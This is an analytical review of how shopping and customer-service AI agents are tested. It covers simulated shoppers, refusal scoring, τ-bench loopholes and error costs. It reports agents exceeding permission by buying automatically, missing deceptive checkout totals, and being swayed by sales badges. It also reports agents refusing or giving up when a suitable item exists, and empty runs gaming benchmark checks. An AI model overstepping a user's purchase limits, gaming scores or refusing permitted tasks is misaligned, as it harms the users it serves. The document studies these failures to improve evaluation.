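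The researchers combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Four of the measures cover how customers talk, one covers their ratings of the agent, and one covers how often the agent succeeds. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini to be less forthcoming and more willing to push back, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its success rates moved further from the human ones. Instructions to talk more like a person can have unintended effects, and in CustomerSim they changed some shoppers' decisions.

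These human conversations can't show how often people depart from their instructions, because Zhou and colleagues kept only those in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the assigned customer properly. The filter makes sense for testing agents, since a participant who ignores the task tells them little, but it means the human standard includes only people judged to have followed a written role.

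### An average can hide large errors

Seshadri and colleagues used fewer tasks but a more varied group of people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, based on how many times, from zero to five, the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer.

Averaged over the six levels, the agent's success rate was therefore 50% by design with simulated customers, and it was 45.2% with participants in the United States. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The gap at each level averaged 15.1 points, weighted by the number of human conversations. On tasks where the agent always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it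 succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

The first gap is partly a result of how the researchers chose the tasks. If a task is included because the agent failed it five times out of five, the agent's success rate on it can only stay the same or rise in later attempts, even with the same simulator. This doesn't explain the second gap, where people made the task harder.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real customers and 45 with simulated ones. They blamed the customer for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. They attribute the difference to the ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance that people bring to a task. A simulator that always followed its instructions would not reproduce many of these failures.

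The results also depended on who took part. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 points for American participants who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. A simulator can therefore match one group of customers fairly well and another much less well, and a developer has to decide whose behaviour it should match.

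### Asking people whether they agree

An easier check is to show people a simulator's decision and ask whether they would have made the same one. In *Towards Personalized Conversational Sales Agents*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this for simulated shoppers with profiles based on real Amazon purchases and reviews. They showed crowd workers conversations in which the shopper had accepted a recommendation, told them to imagine having the shopper's profile, and asked whether the recommendation or the sales pitch was acceptable. The workers agreed with the simulator more than 90% of the time.

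This is weaker support than it sounds, because the check included only cases in which the simulator had accepted the product. A worker who found everything acceptable would have agreed every time, and the check could not reveal a simulator that rejected too many products. The workers also didn't need the products, weren't spending their own money, and weren't the customers whose purchases had supplied the profiles.

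A participant in a conversation and someone who reads it later can judge it quite differently. In the clothes-shopping study, participants rated their own satisfaction after each conversation, and other people then judged it from the transcript. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. The outside judges agreed much better with a language model that had read the same transcripts (0.58). Meshi and colleagues found closer agreement on whether a shopper had accepted a recommendation, which is easier to see in the text. Outside judges and a model can therefore agree closely because they read a transcript the same way, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right about the customer.

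A rule's result can also differ from the judgment of the person the rule is supposed to represent. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants judged successful 71% of the tasks that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failed. They judged a third of the tasks it had passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement may come from known faults in τ-bench's tasks and checks, but it shows that a fixed answer is not necessarily the customer's.

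### When a faithful shopper should break the rules

One of Kim and colleagues' simulated shoppers wanted a warm winter top for about $30 to $32. She was interested in an $18.75 sweater until the sales agent talked her into a $54.50 pullover. Under Decision Alignment, this would be a false acceptance if her price range was a dealbreaker. Kim and colleagues count it as a success for the sales agent, because one of their two measures of an agent is the share of accepted items that exceed the shopper's budget. Judging whether the shopper was realistic would require knowing how often real people with that budget give in to that pitch, which neither measure shows.

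If real customers sometimes break their own stated rules, a faithful simulator has to break them too, and it will lose points on DA. Suppose that 100 people with Ruth's limits see only the 2.2 kg Cedar and the $1,100 Elm, and that 20 of them buy the Elm anyway. Three simulators could then score as follows:

| Simulator | Purchases in 100 conversations | DA | Matches the real customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
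| Always keeps to the limits | none | 1.00 | no, it misses 20 sales |
| Gives in as often as people do | 20 Elms | 0.80 | yes |
| Gives in to the wrong offer | 20 Cedars | 0.80 | no, they bought the Elm |

The most faithful simulator scores lower than the strictest one and the same as one that makes mistakes real customers don't make. So neither a high nor a low DA shows that a simulator is realistic. Gemma 3's score of 0.417 doesn't show that it behaves more like real customers than ChatGPT-5.6 does, because people may keep to their limits far more often than Gemma 3 does, or break them in different situations.

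None of these studies measured how often real shoppers exceed a limit they have stated. Pruksachatkun and colleagues compare their models with human shoppers on language but not on decisions. They report no human DA, so people might score higher or lower than the best model's 0.731. WebShop's human experts had a 60% success rate, which suggests that a perfect score would be unusual, but they were following someone else's instructions. People shopping for themselves may be more careful about their needs, or more willing to change their minds.

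The right standard depends on what the agent is for. An agent that buys a laptop on Ruth's behalf should keep to her limits and not buy the Elm, even though 20 people in 100 would have given in to the seller. Adherence is also the right standard for a simulated user in an elicitation test such as τ-Rec, where the user's mistakes can lower the assistant's score.

Simulated shoppers used to predict sales or train a sales agent should be judged by how closely they match real customers. Pruksachatkun and colleagues name sales training and economic simulations among the uses of their simulated shoppers. For these uses, a higher DA is an improvement only until the shoppers keep to their limits as often as real customers do. Training a sales agent on shoppers that give in less often than real customers would mislead it as much as training it on shoppers that give in too often.

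Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents on a large set of tasks with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order. For a sales agent, these people would need to be real customers, because participants who are assigned a goal can't decide they no longer want it.

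## How much credit a refusal to choose deserves

The tests differ in how they score an agent that leaves without choosing anything. Suppose the sales assistant shows Ruth's agent only the Cedar and the Elm, although the Birch is also in stock, and the agent leaves without buying. Decision Alignment (DA) gives the agent full marks, because neither laptop on offer would have suited her. τ-Rec would give it no marks, because its agents do their own searching and a suitable laptop was in stock. *AcCoRD* would also give it no marks, because it never rewards ending without a purchase.

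The tests also disagree about whether the agent has to say that it is refusing:

| Test | Credit for leaving when something would have done | Credit for leaving when nothing would have done | Does a silent exit count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomerSim (DA) | 0 | 1 | yes |
| τ-Rec | 0 | 1 | no, the agent must admit that nothing fits |
| *AcCoRD* | 0 | the situation never arises | no |

AcCoRD's zero for buying nothing is less harsh than it looks, because every impossible wish has a fallback and there is always something to buy. An agent ends up with nothing only if it reaches the limit of 50 actions or 20 turns of conversation. The zero therefore penalizes taking too long to choose, and the test can't show whether an agent would refuse when it should.

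Scoring unfinished tasks as zero can change a conclusion. When a prompt made Llama 3.1 70B flag uncertainty before each step, the average outcome score of its finished shopping tasks rose from 0.644 to 0.703. But it finished only 56% of the tasks instead of 72%, so its task score, which includes the zeros, fell from 0.464 to 0.394. The average for finished tasks may have risen because the model chose better, or only because it left more of the harder tasks unfinished.

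### Leaving before the first offer

DA's rule for rejections has a gap, because an empty offered set can't contain anything acceptable:

$$
a = \varnothing \ \text{ and } \ R = \varnothing \ \Rightarrow \ R \cap A = \varnothing \ \Rightarrow \ \mathrm{DA} = 1
$$

In CustomerSim, the salesperson opens by asking what the shopper is looking for, so a shopper that leaves in its first message never hears an offer. A shopper that always did this would have a DA of 1.00 under the formula, higher than the best model's 0.731.

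Pruksachatkun and colleagues treat these early exits as errors and report them separately. Qwen3 tried to end 26.8% of its conversations in the first message, including 41% of those about games. If every early exit earned a point, exits would account for 0.268 of Qwen3's DA of 0.480, more than half, and Qwen3 would have been right in only 29% of the other conversations.

The paper doesn't state how the researchers scored early exits, but its figures show that the exits weren't left out. Qwen3 scored 0.460 on games, which fits 46 correct decisions in 100 conversations. Leaving out the 41 early exits would reduce the total to 59 conversations, and no whole number of correct decisions out of 59 gives 0.460.

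Not every early exit earned a point. With the style instructions, GLM-4.6V's DA on watches was 0.169, or 14 correct decisions in 83 conversations, so at least 34 of its 48 early exits there earned nothing. This is most likely because the conversations continued after GLM tried to end them. In one transcript, GLM calls the function that ends the conversation several times, and the salesperson keeps replying.

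Qwen3's results on games also indicate that early exits probably account for much less of its score than the formula would allow. The style instructions eliminated its 41 early exits there, and its DA rose from 0.460 to 0.550. If all 41 exits had earned a point before, Qwen3 would have gone from 5 correct decisions in the other 59 conversations to 55 in 100, which is a lot to expect from a change of style. Still, another team that applied the formula as printed would give every early exit full credit.

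Requiring R to be non-empty would close the gap, but it would also deny credit to a shopper who rightly leaves after the salesperson searches properly, finds nothing and makes no recommendation. R can be empty because the shop had nothing suitable or because the shopper never asked. It would be better to give credit for a refusal only if the shopper has stated its needs and given the salesperson a chance to search.

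### The mix of offers

Even when every shopper waits for an offer, its score depends on how often the offers include something acceptable. Let *p* be the share of conversations in which they do. Let *h* be how often the chooser makes a correct acceptance in those conversations, and *c* how often it makes a correct rejection in the rest. Then:

$$
\mathrm{DA} = p\,h + (1-p)\,c
$$

A chooser that always refuses has *h* = 0 and *c* = 1, so it scores 1 − *p*. Here it is beside three invented choosers:

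| Chooser | *h* | *c* | DA at *p* = 0.3 | DA at *p* = 0.6 | DA at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Timid | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Rash | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Steady | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The choosers' ranking depends on how common acceptable offers are, even though their behaviour stays the same. When acceptable offers are rare, the timid chooser comes first and constant refusal ties with the steady chooser. When they are common, the rash chooser comes first.

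Pruksachatkun and colleagues don't report *p*, so it is hard to judge how good a DA of 0.731 is. An agent that always refused would match that score if 27% of conversations contained an acceptable offer, and would beat Gemma 3's 0.417 if fewer than 58% did.

The chooser also partly determines *p*, because CustomerSim's salesperson searches with whatever the shopper has told it. Suppose two shoppers have equally good judgement, each buying correctly in 60% of the conversations that include an acceptable offer and leaving correctly in 90% of those that don't. The first describes its needs fully, hears an acceptable offer in 80% of its conversations and scores 0.66. The second is vague, hears one in only 40% and scores 0.78. The second scores higher because its vagueness made it harder for the salesperson to find an acceptable offer.

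τ-Rec avoids this by judging a refusal against the whole catalogue. A suitable film exists in 55 of its 60 tasks, whatever the agent asks or finds, so every agent faces the same mix. The price is that the score no longer isolates the final decision, because it also depends on the search.

### Passing by doing nothing

Customer-service tests have had the same problem with refusals. In τ-bench's airline tasks, some customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the scoring checks that the booking database is unchanged. But the database would also be unchanged if the agent never replied.

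Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited the test in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, it beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed about 35%.

Stronger models did not always beat an empty run, which passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on all 50 tasks with the same agent software. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, but at least seven runs fell below 38%, including GPT-5 at 30% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. DeepSeek R1 passed only five tasks, so it must have failed at least 14 of those 19, which required no change, most likely by changing something it should have left alone. An empty run would score higher than these models, but it would be useless to any customer with a valid request.

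A later audit confirmed that the problem also affects the retail tasks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Zhang, Motaali and colleagues fed prepared runs to τ-bench's scoring program, and an empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks. The program correctly passed a correct run, and it failed the same run after the researchers corrupted one database entry. It also failed a run that gave the customer a wrong answer. The weakness affects only tasks in which nothing should change and the agent has no particular information to give.

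τ-bench isn't the only test with this weakness. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, includes questions whose correct answer is "N/A", and Zhu and colleagues found that the language model marking them accepted an empty reply.

Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks now offers a cleaned set of 26 of the original 50, leaving out tasks with faults such as wrong answer keys, unclear instructions, or answers that break the airline's own rules. Sierra, which maintains τ-bench, has since released a newer version, τ³-bench, with many corrections by outside contributors to the airline, retail and telecoms tasks. According to Pruksachatkun and colleagues, the update also clarified what the simulated customers want.

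Even with better answer keys, an agent that does nothing will still pass tasks where the customer makes a forbidden request, because the correct result is an unchanged database. To catch this, the scoring also has to check that the agent told the customer no.

### When a guess beats a refusal

A test can also give refusals too little credit. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens in question answering. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know".

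The same reasoning applies to AcCoRD. The protein powder that contains milk meets five of the shopper's six wishes and scores 0.83, while an empty basket scores zero. Before time runs out, an agent maximizing its score should therefore buy any powder that meets at least one wish, even if it seems the powder would make the shopper ill.

τ-Rec gives some credit for refusing, but not enough to discourage guessing. Nothing fits in only 8% of its tasks. An agent with no other clue about whether a task is impossible should therefore submit any film that has a better than 8% chance of meeting all the requirements. Agents such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recommended nothing in two thirds of its attempts, would probably have scored higher with some long shots.

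Under DA, an agent should buy whenever the best item on offer is more likely to be acceptable than all the items are to be unacceptable. That requires a better than even chance if there is only one item, but the chance can be lower if there are several. Suppose Ruth's agent sees two laptops whose weights the shop doesn't know. It estimates a 40% chance that only the first is light enough, a 40% chance that only the second is, and a 20% chance that neither is. Buying the first laptop will earn the point 40% of the time and leaving will earn it 20% of the time, so the agent should buy, even though the laptop will probably be too heavy for Ruth.

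### Reporting the two situations separately

The simplest remedy is to report *h* and *c* separately. Readers can then see from the timid chooser's 0.40 and 0.95 that it refuses too often, and from the rash chooser's 0.85 and 0.30 that it refuses too rarely. They can also work out the combined score each would get in a shop with a different *p*.

If a ranking needs a single number, it can use *balanced accuracy*, the unweighted mean of *h* and *c*, which counts both situations equally however often each occurs. A chooser that always refuses scores 0.50 at any *p*, and one that always buys scores at most 0.50 because it never makes a correct rejection. The steady chooser scores 0.70, the timid one 0.68 and the rash one 0.58.

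The τ-Rec results give an idea of what the split can reveal. Narasimhan and Narasimhan don't report success on the impossible tasks, but they do report how often each agent broke the rule about admitting that nothing fits. The five impossible tasks account for 20 of each agent's 240 attempts. If an agent succeeded in every one of these 20 attempts in which it kept that rule, the rates would be roughly:

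| Agent | All tasks | A suitable film exists | Nothing fits | Mean of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum reasoning | 0.57 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Always says that nothing fits | 0.08 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

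DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 look almost equal across all tasks combined and on the tasks with a suitable film. On the impossible tasks, DeepSeek never broke the rule, while GPT-5.4 broke it in about 7 of 20 attempts. Gemini also does well on the impossible tasks, but it recommended nothing most of the time, so its high rate there is only weak evidence of good judgement.

The last column also shows the danger of averaging. GPT-5 mini scores almost as high as GPT-5.4, despite doing far worse when a suitable film exists, because it did better in three of the 20 impossible attempts. Those 20 attempts cover only five tasks but count as much as the other 220. A test that uses the balanced figure therefore needs many more impossible tasks than τ-Rec has. CustomerSim includes some personas that no product suits, but the paper doesn't give the number.

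Separate rates also don't account for differences in the offers shoppers receive. In CustomerSim, a shopper that explains its needs badly may be offered only obviously unsuitable products, which are easy to refuse, while a clearer shopper may have to turn down near misses. Both kinds of refusal would count towards *c*.

### Comparing with an agent that does nothing

Another remedy is to publish the score of an agent that never acts. This takes almost no compute, since it requires no language model, and it would have exposed the problem with τ-bench's airline tasks before anyone compared models on them. Zhu and colleagues include baseline comparisons in their checklist for benchmark designers. Pruksachatkun co-wrote the checklist, but the CustomerSim results don't include a shopper that always refuses.

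CustomerSim has two possible baselines of this kind. One is a shopper that leaves at once, which would test whether the scoring gives credit for leaving without hearing any offers. The other is a shopper that listens and then refuses every offer. Its score can be calculated from the existing logs, because it equals the share of each model's conversations that contained no acceptable offer. If Claude scored 0.72, its judgement added 42 points if constant refusal would have earned 0.30 on the same offers, but only 2 points if constant refusal would have earned 0.70.

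Comparison with a trivial baseline can also test a scoring method. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared two human annotators' verdicts on τ²-bench conversations with those of four automatic scoring methods. The methods agreed with the annotators between 60% and 67% of the time on whether the agent had followed company policy. A rule that marked every conversation as compliant agreed 69% of the time, more often than any of the four methods.

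A baseline can show only that a score is easy to reach. It doesn't show which decisions a model got right, so it is most useful when reported with the separate rates.

### Giving every agent the same offers

If the problem is that each shopper creates its own mix of offers, the test could set the offers in advance. Every agent playing Ruth would see the Birch and the Cedar in one conversation, and the Cedar and the Elm in another. It should buy in the first and leave without buying in the second. Then *p* is 0.5 for everyone, and no agent gains by being vague.

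Fixed lists also allow a stricter score that gives credit only when the agent gets both conversations right. An agent that always refuses or always buys gets zero. If successes in the two conversations are independent, the steady chooser gets 0.49, the timid one 0.38 and the rash one 0.26.

Replacing the salesperson with a printed list would make the test less realistic, because CustomerSim partly tests whether a shopper can hold out against persuasion. A compromise would be to let the salesperson talk freely but recommend only the products on the list. The researchers then couldn't see whether the shopper's questions lead to better offers, but they could test that separately with a salesperson that is free to search.

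### Making the agent say why

τ-Rec's requirement that an agent admit when nothing fits deals with silence. An agent that crashes, runs out of turns or never replies gets no credit for a refusal it didn't make. It is also better for the user. If Ruth's agent tells her that no suitable laptop is in stock, she can raise her budget or try another shop. If it goes quiet, she doesn't know whether it has finished.

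Requiring an explicit refusal stops silence from earning credit, but it doesn't correct for the base rate. An agent that answered every request with "nothing fits" would still score 1 − *p*, and an airline agent that refused every customer would probably still pass many of the tasks that an empty run passes now.

Requiring the agent to explain its refusal makes the test harder. Ruth's agent would have to report that the Cedar is too heavy and the Elm too expensive, and a program could check both claims against the catalogue. If the agent said that the Cedar was too expensive, it would have made the right decision for a wrong reason and might well buy a heavy laptop next time. Checking reasons this way suits tests like τ-Rec, where each requirement refers to a field in the catalogue. CustomerSim lists which products are acceptable but not why the others fail, so someone would have to add the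 reasons by hand or have a language model judge the agent's explanation.

Im's results suggest caution about using a language model as the judge. Human annotators identified 11 conversations in which an agent had made a change that the rules forbade, such as cancelling a booking that had to stand. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, both with and without the company's policy. The strongest model Im tried passed 6 of them without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

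A rule that used no language model caught all 11. It only checked that the agent had changed the database if the task called for a change, and had left it alone otherwise. But under this rule, an agent that says nothing to a customer with a forbidden request also gets credit for a "correct refusal". The annotators instead judged the task as a whole by whether the agent had properly refused the request or redirected the customer. A test could use the simple rule to score the decision and a separate check to score the explanation, so that a lenient judge could not count a forbidden purchase as a success.

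## Whether the two kinds of error should weigh the same

Decision Alignment (DA) takes off the same point whether Ruth's agent buys the 2.2 kg Cedar or leaves without the Birch. Ruth would probably mind buying the Cedar more. If the shop refuses returns, she has spent $820 on a laptop she won't carry. If the agent passes up the Birch, she still has her money and can send the agent back tomorrow.

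Equal weighting does have advantages. The score stays a plain count of right decisions, and nobody has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), a paper on programs that may decline to classify an item, notes that methods that weight errors by their seriousness need information that developers usually lack.

But a score that treats the two kinds of error alike still assumes that they are equally bad. In *A Functionality-Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Web Agents in E-commerce Domains*, Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026) complain that shopping tests typically check whether the agent finished the request and ignore the harm it can do, such as buying the wrong item or deleting a saved address. Abdollahpouri and colleagues say that how much error a user can tolerate depends on the stakes and on whether the decision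 is reversible. A user can tolerate far more error when buying a $6 pack of batteries than when buying a house.

Waiting can also be the worse mistake. If the agent passes up the last affordable seat on a flight to a wedding, Ruth misses the wedding, whereas if it had booked a refundable ticket, she could have cancelled it.

### How sure an agent should be before it buys

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, should decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining, the program should answer only when its best guess has a better than 1 − *c* chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, which requires a probability above 0.8.

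In Chow's rule, declining costs the same whatever the right answer was. A shopper's departure is different, because it costs nothing if the item was unacceptable. So suppose there is one laptop on offer, with a probability *p* of being acceptable. Let $c_F$ be the cost of a false acceptance and $c_M$ the cost of a missed acceptance, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

$$
\text{expected cost of buying} = (1-p)\,c_F \qquad \text{expected cost of leaving} = p\,c_M
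$$

The agent should buy when buying has the lower expected cost:

$$
(1-p)\,c_F < p\,c_M \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}
$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the agent should buy the laptop when it is more likely than not to be acceptable. If a wrong purchase is four times as bad as a missed one, the agent needs to be more than 80% sure. For the flight to the wedding, a missed purchase might be four times as bad as a wrong one, so anything above a 20% chance would be enough. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, which agrees with the more general result in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) for a classifier that isn't allowed to decline to classify.

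When there are several items, the agent compares the best of them with leaving. In the earlier example of two laptops of unknown weight, buying the first was the better choice under DA, although it had only a 40% chance of being light enough. At four to one, buying it has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Leaving has an expected penalty of 0.8, the chance that one of the two was suitable, so the agent should leave.

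### Two agents with the same score

Two hypothetical agents each go through 100 conversations, 50 with an acceptable offer and 50 without. The bold agent is right in 45 of the conversations with an acceptable offer and 25 of those without. The cautious agent is right in 25 of the conversations with an acceptable offer and 45 of those without. Both have a DA of 0.70.

The bold agent made 25 false acceptances and 5 missed ones. If a false acceptance counts four times as much as a missed one, the bold agent's weighted error is 25 × 4 + 5 = 105. The cautious agent made 5 false acceptances and 25 missed ones, for a weighted error of 5 × 4 + 25 = 45. An agent that never bought anything would have a weighted error of 50, less than half the bold agent's.

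Signal detection theory separates how well an agent tells good offers from bad ones (its *sensitivity*, d′) from how readily it buys (its *leaning*). Let *h* be the share of conversations with an acceptable offer in which the agent buys, and *f* the share of the others in which it buys. Then:

$$
d' = z(h) - z(f) \qquad \text{leaning} = -\frac{z(h) + z(f)}{2}
$$

The function *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The bold agent has *h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5, which gives a d′ of 1.28 and a leaning of −0.64. The cautious agent has *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, which gives the same d′ and a leaning of +0.64. The agents judge laptops equally well and differ only in how much evidence they require.

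Here they are beside two more invented agents with about the same sensitivity:

| Agent | Correct acceptances, of 50 | Correct rejections, of 50 | DA | Cost at four to one | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 45 | 25 | 0.70 | 105 | −0.64 |
| Even | 37 | 37 | 0.74 | 65 | 0 |
| Cautious | 25 | 45 | 0.70 | 45 | +0.64 |
| Very cautious | 16 | 48 | 0.64 | 42 | +1.11 |

The very cautious agent does roughly what the 80% rule requires, if the bell-curve assumption holds. It has the lowest cost but also the lowest DA. A developer who picked the agent with the highest DA would choose the even agent, whose mistakes cost about 50% more than the very cautious agent's.

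These sensitivities assume that no agent buys a wrong item when a right one is on offer. Real agents do make this mistake, and a two-by-two table has no cell for it. The costs are easier to adapt, because a wrong purchase counts the same whatever else was available. If all 5 of the bold agent's missed acceptances had been wrong purchases, its cost would rise from 105 to 120, but its DA would stay at 0.70.

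### Which way shopping agents err

A DA figure alone can't show whether an agent tends to accept too much or too little. Pruksachatkun and colleagues describe their shoppers as overly lenient, but they base this on reading transcripts, and their results don't separate false acceptances from missed acceptances.

The most direct evidence comes from Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*. They gave 16 models a shopper's history, a suitable product and the job of buying it. They then changed one fact at a time, for example by making the sale final or removing the information about fit. Fifteen people read the same cases as if they were the shopper and chose whether the agent could buy automatically, had to confirm first, or could not buy.

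On average, the models bought automatically in 62% of the cases where the person had not allowed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at 39%, and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B did worst at 87%. When the person would have let the agent buy, the models failed to do so only about 15% of the time.

This is partly due to the prompt, which stated that the user did not want interruptions and that stopping at a recommendation would leave the task unfinished. The researchers also varied the user's instruction from "buy only if certain, else ask" to "just buy the best match". Under the cautious wordings, the models mostly held back more than people would. Under the most permissive one, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini and two others went far past what people allowed, while GPT-5 and the Gemini models still tended to be too cautious. A developer can therefore make an agent more or less cautious by changing one sentence,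 though the effect is much larger for some models than for others.

The models responded well to a stated price limit. Even models that bought everything below the limit almost never bought an item priced 20% above it. They responded much less to a final sale, although that should do the most to make a false acceptance worse. Under the most permissive instruction, they bought 83% of non-returnable clothes and booked 90% of non-refundable hotel rooms.

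The human judgments are a rough standard because the fifteen judges came mostly from the researchers' network, were not spending their own money, and often disagreed. But even when the product fitted, the price was normal and returns were allowed, the judges stopped short of automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments.

Deceptive shops also push agents towards buying. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) altered a simulated shop so that, for example, the total at checkout was 20% too high. GPT-5.1 consistently missed the inflated total, even when told to check it and stop if it was wrong. With only a brief warning about untrustworthy sites, it completed 59% of these tasks, more than any other agent. The test counts such a purchase as both successful and unsafe, so an agent that misses the problem can have a higher success rate than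 one that notices it and stops.

Sales language can also draw agents to the wrong item. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one product met every requirement and the others each missed one. The researchers added a line such as "Only 1 Left" or a claim of high sales to one of the weaker products. Models including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 often chose that product, although they could identify the right one without the added line. The missing requirement was a secondary one, such as a preferred brand, so a real buyer might still have accepted some of these choices.

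Ranking and badges had large effects on AI agents' choices in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), which randomized the layout of a mock shop. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label made selection slightly less likely. All three models tested favored the top row, and telling them to ignore position barely helped. The shopper in these trials had stated no requirements. When the researchers specified a budget, color or brand, the newest models almost never chose a product that violated it. Badges and position may therefore matter most when the user has left a requirement unstated.

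In the mock shop, a low-stock tag had no effect on a product's chances of being chosen, or slightly reduced them. In the study by Shimizu and colleagues, it raised purchases of poorly documented products by 12 percentage points under the most permissive instruction. The two studies tested different things, so their results need not conflict. Scarcity may make an agent less willing to wait without making it prefer one product to another.

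Most of this evidence comes from tests that ask the agent to buy something, and agents in the badge and sales-language tests had to pick a product, so they had little or no chance to be too cautious. Narasimhan and Narasimhan tested film agents that had to search and could give up, and these agents often recommended nothing when a suitable film existed. So current agents seem to err towards buying when they are shown a product and told to finish, and towards giving up when they have to find the product themselves.

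A test can show the direction of an error by reporting two figures. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) measures a cart's *precision*, the share of its contents that the customer wanted, and its *recall*, the share of the wanted items that it contains. If a customer wants a mouse and a keyboard, a cart with both plus two unwanted cables has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. A cart with only the mouse has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Both carts fail a strict check, even though the first agent bought too much and the second too little.

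### Adding to a cart, paying and asking

Equal weights are easier to defend for CustomerSim than for an agent with Ruth's credit card. A wrong laptop in a cart does little harm until someone pays for it, and CustomerSim ends without payment when the shopper adds a product to its cart. The shoppers are also simulated, so no real customer ends up with the Cedar. Either error can mislead a developer who trains a sales agent on these shoppers, and there is no obvious reason to count one as four times worse than the other.

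For that agent, the required confidence should rise with each step towards payment. The ratios here are only examples:

| The agent's action | Cost ratio, false to missed | How sure it should be |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the laptop to a cart that Ruth will review | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Pays, with returns allowed | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Pays in a final sale | 19 to 1 | 95% |

A model's results can change greatly depending on which actions a test counts as a commitment. Shimizu and colleagues count adding a product to the cart, and by that standard Llama 4 Maverick committed to 77% of the products with missing or conflicting evidence. If only checkout and payment counted, the figure would be 10%, because the model often stopped at the cart.

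An agent can also ask Ruth before it pays. Chow's original rule fits well here, because the interruption is equally inconvenient for her whatever she answers. Suppose the penalty is 4 points for a wrong purchase, 1 point for a missed one, and 0.5 points for a question that settles the matter. The agent should buy if it is more than 87.5% sure, not buy if it is less than 50% sure, and ask in between. If the penalty for a question were more than 0.8 points, asking would never be worthwhile.

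Asking only when necessary can avoid many interruptions. In one experiment, Shimizu and colleagues had a second, cheaper model check the product information whenever an agent was about to buy. If the information didn't settle the shopper's main concern, the agent had to ask first. The check stopped every purchase on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, it led to 181 questions, compared with 657 if the agents had asked every time. However, the researchers had planted the gaps in the evidence and did not try the check in a real shop.

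### Who should set the costs

Ruth lives with the mistakes, so she should set the ratio. A shop would probably choose a lower one, since it earns money on a wrong sale unless she returns the laptop. She could set the ratio by saying how many wasted trips she would accept to avoid one wrong purchase. If she says four, the agent should be at least 80% sure that a laptop fits her constraints before choosing it.

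People find it hard to settle such questions in advance. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules for what an agent could do without asking them. Of the 140 rules, 114 required the agent to ask when the action came up. Approving each action as it arose protected participants better than the rules did. Under the rules, agents took 148 actions that went beyond what the task required, and users had approved 133 of them, so asking Ruth a question protects her only if she thinks about her answer.

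Another approach is to infer the ratio from examples. Trained on 30 to 40 of a person's own judgments, a simple model built by Shimizu and colleagues predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase, with a median accuracy of 79%. A similar model trained on other people's judgments did much worse. For the one judge who labeled every case, a model trained on decisions about clothes failed to predict decisions about hotels. People were more willing to let the agent book a room than buy clothes, so Ruth might need a different ratio for each kind of purchase.

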